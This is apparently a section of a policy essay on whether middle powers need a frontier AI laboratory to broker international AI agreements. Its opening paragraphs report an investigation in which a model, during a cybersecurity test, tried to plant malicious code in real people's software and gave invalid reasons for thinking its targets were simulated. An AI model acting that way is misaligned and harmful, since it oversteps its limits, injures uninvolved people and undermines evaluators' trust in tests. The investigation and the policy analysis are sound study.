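Its most revealing work in 2026 investigated an accident during a cybersecurity test in July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it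 said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, but it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

A treaty drafter could use this finding, because a rule that let a company dismiss bad behaviour when the model thought it was in a test would excuse much of what the institute saw. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence that a model is unsafe, even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

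The accident also showed that testing needs secure facilities. The AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. After the accident, it suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control over internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A small country setting up its own institute would have to pay for similar precautions.

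Officials would learn from a national laboratory how companies train models and what they do with them before release. Outside testers see less of this because companies usually choose which models to hand over and when. But a French or Canadian laboratory could not show its government what OpenAI or a Chinese company was training. Governments can also hire people with the relevant experience. The British institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, much as Sweden's disarmament experts came from its weapons programme.

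### Getting access to the companies

What outside testers can learn depends on being given access. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 that goodwill was not enough. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute, which had never happened before with an Anthropic model. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models.

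The American government seems to have been at least partly responsible. By 11 October the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

This episode is strong evidence that having a laboratory at home does not guarantee access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the institute probably had the best reputation of any government tester, yet Britain lost access to the other leading companies' models until Washington changed its mind.

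Even paying customers can lose access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, the more restricted public version of Mythos, and stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy and two colleagues expect tighter restrictions if AI progress speeds up (*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

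A broker that can't rely on developers' goodwill may be able to get access to their models by law. The European Union has no frontier laboratory, but its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, and fine developers that refuse. This power comes from the size of the market, so a smaller country acting alone would have less of it. Even the EU could fail to get access if a company kept its best model out of Europe or if the US government forbade the company to cooperate.

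Some people inside the AI companies might welcome outside pressure. At a meeting of AI policy experts in Ottawa in June, one advocate said they had met staff working on frontier models at several American companies who distrusted their own government and wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, and BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* does not name the speaker because the meeting's rules prevented it. In the same week as the meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly called instead for a coalition led by the United States.

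### Bargaining without a laboratory

An adviser at the same Ottawa meeting said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not have the right chips to make such a call. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Newman argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era.

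A treaty without the United States and China would cover less than a fifth of the world's computing power, which supports the pessimists. But countries have other sources of bargaining power, and a laboratory would be expensive for most of them.

Control over part of the supply chain is probably more useful to a broker than its own laboratory. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by how fast AI improves and how far the best models lead cheap alternatives. Being an essential supplier helps a country in almost all of them, most of all where a few American companies pull far ahead and their government restricts access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in part of the supply chain, along with aligning with one superpower, pooling efforts with other countries, or buying from several sources. Aligning with one superpower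 is risky for a would-be broker, because the other might stop trusting it.

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht considers how a country might use such power to slow AI down. The Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and a large group of countries could regulate AI strictly enough to reduce AI companies' income and discourage investment. Leicht calls the export option a "desperation move" because it might hurt the Dutch economy, and notes that the companies would still have their home markets if other countries regulated AI.

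Governments have already used bargaining power of this kind. According to Leicht, the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy supplies to persuade Washington to loosen its chip export rules. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022, South Korea won exemptions for its companies' factories in China. But both governments wanted to buy or sell more technology, and the United States could agree without restraining its own companies. Neither example shows that the same power could make Washington or Beijing accept limits on new models.

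Dependence could also weaken a broker during negotiations. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should give almost anything in exchange for frontier models, including energy and building permits for American cloud companies. A government that had made such a deal would have more to lose by pressing for rules the companies disliked.

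The danger is smaller if good substitutes exist. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, which anyone can download, had cybersecurity skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A country that lost access to American models could therefore use fairly recent Chinese ones without having its own laboratory, at least for cybersecurity work. It would then depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, and that dependence might worry the American government more than it helped the broker.

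Leicht sees a modest role for national AI companies. France's Mistral, for example, could be a shared backup for European countries in case the United States cut them off from its AI. That would make a government harder to threaten but would not give it influence over what the leading AI developers build.

Votes give countries little influence unless the powerful states want something from them. In the 1960s the superpowers needed other countries to give up nuclear weapons, and in return they accepted Mexico's additions to the NPT. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit frontier AI, they would need other countries to refuse to host the data centres of companies trying to avoid the limits. Countries with spare electricity, such as Norway and the Gulf states, could then ask for something in return, but they have little leverage until the United States and China want such an agreement.

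### Does a national AI company compromise a broker?

Canada and Norway gained credibility by giving up their own mines and cluster munitions. A government with a frontier laboratory could do something similar by submitting it to strict tests before asking others to follow. A government without one has nothing comparable to offer, but it also has no company to protect.

The negotiations on the EU's AI Act show how a company can affect a government's position. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. That November, as the talks neared their end, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed these duties. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a French developer then seven months old, and Aleph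 Alpha, a German one, had both lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. In December the negotiators agreed on transparency duties for general-purpose models and heavier duties for those that posed "systemic risk". They presumed that a model posed such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a level that few models had reached.

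Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably strengthened their governments' reluctance to accept strict rules rather than created it. Italy took the same position without an AI company as prominent as either, and many European politicians feared that strict rules would drive technology businesses away. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of AI start-ups in which half expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe and 16 per cent were considering stopping their AI work or moving abroad. Start-ups have an interest in giving such answers, but ministers still had to take them into account.

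By 2026 France was one of the most active brokers. It pressed the Security Council to take up AI and organised the Paris declaration, which the French AI company Mistral signed. Having a national AI company did not stop the French government from convening its rivals.

The two episodes conflict less than they seem to, because in 2023 France resisted binding rules that could have applied to Mistral, while in 2026 it sponsored voluntary promises with no penalties. The Norway-Finland Call asks for "mandatory" testing, and France did not sign it at its launch. That would fit a wish to protect Mistral, but Macron may just have preferred to lead his own initiative. A better test would be whether France would accept binding duties that cost Mistral money.

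A government whose leading AI company is behind the frontier may also look self-interested as a broker. A treaty restricting only the most capable models might leave France's Mistral free to catch up while American companies had to slow down. The United States could then suspect France of using safety to help its own industry. It would be hard to accuse Norway or Costa Rica of this.

Leicht also warns that national AI companies can distort a government's judgment. Ministers who have put public money into one do not like to admit that it will never reach the frontier, so they wait for results and delay other plans. A broker with such a company might postpone an agreement that would make the company's second-rank position permanent.

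### Tran's case for capable brokers

Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* makes the most developed scholarly argument that technical capability helps a state broker agreements. It is about "technological swing states", middle powers that have substantial technology of their own and have not fully aligned with either Washington or Beijing.

The argument is that even developers cannot fully explain why their AI models behave as they do, and access to a model's weights does not solve this. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and compulsory disclosure, as they do with medicines whose effects nobody completely understands. The United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims about AI, but a third country with competent and trusted institutions could certify systems for both, or translate between their rules.

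Tran supports this with three cases:

| State | Source of its capability | What Tran credits it with |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Over 60 per cent of the world's memory chips | Delaying a choice between the United States and China, and winning exemptions from American export controls |
| Singapore | Data centres, undersea cables and respected regulators | Building rules that fit several countries' systems, including an AI governance framework of 2019 |
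| India | Software engineers, digital public services and wide diplomatic ties | Shifting international discussion of AI towards development while it hosted the G20 in 2023 |

None of these capabilities is a frontier laboratory. Tran says that India is not dominant in frontier models, and attributes Singapore's influence to its infrastructure and the credibility of its rules. The paper is therefore better evidence that a broker needs technical competence than that it needs a laboratory.

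The cases are also weak evidence that capability causes influence. Tran chose three capable states and did not compare them with less capable ones, so readers cannot tell whether Singapore succeeded because of its data centres or its skilled diplomats. South Korea's exemptions protected Samsung and SK Hynix but did not bring the United States and China closer to an agreement. None of the three states persuaded the two powers to accept a limit on AI. Tran acknowledges some of these limitations, describes the network theory as a way of thinking about the cases rather than a formal model, and leaves out other possible brokers, such as Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

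Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison. The United States and China both endorsed the statement from India's February summit, while neither the Norway-Finland Call nor the Paris declaration was endorsed by both. That fits Tran's theory, although the statement was not binding. Singapore signed the Call and suggested a UN convention. But South Korea and India did not sign the Call at its launch and were not on the published lists for the Paris declaration, while Norway, which has far less AI industry than either, started the Call and signed the declaration. Technical strength seems to help a country bring powerful states to a meeting, but it does not make the country want to broker limits.

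Tran's idea of a trusted certifier also resembles Norway's role alongside Britain. If Washington and Beijing agreed to test their models, Singapore or Norway might supply inspectors, look after the seals and records, and run agreed tests that revealed only whether a model had passed. The inspectors would face a version of the initialization problem. They would have to confirm that the model they were testing was the one the company actually used, and running a laboratory at home would not enable them to do so.

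### Which jobs need a laboratory

A broker's jobs differ in how much technical knowledge they require:

| Job | What it requires for frontier AI | Need for a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the issue on the agenda | A seat in a forum and a proposal that others find hard to dismiss | None |
| Convening | Money, a venue and enough standing to attract ministers and company heads | None, though a well-known company may help |
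| Drafting | People who understand training and testing, and regular access to models | Low if the companies cooperate, higher if they do not |
| Mediating between Washington and Beijing | The trust of both governments | None, and a laboratory could make the mediator look like a competitor |
| Checking compliance | Access guaranteed by the treaty, secure facilities and trained inspectors | Low |
| Offering restraint in exchange for restraint | Something that the United States or China wants to see limited | High |

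A laboratory would help a broker most with drafting. The drafters have to define a dangerous capability, choose tests for it, and decide when during training a company must run them. The test ban negotiators could rely on experts who had worked on comparable details for nearly 20 years, but nobody has done that for frontier AI. A drafting government would need advice from people who had seen recent models under development, whom it could hire or borrow from a testing institute. Norway's agreement with Britain to share testing methods is a cheap way to begin.

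Only a state that has a technology can offer to limit its own use in exchange for limits by others. A small laboratory would give a state little to offer, because a pause by Mistral or Cohere would not make the United States or China feel safer. Those two countries would have to agree to limits with each other, no matter who drafted the agreement.
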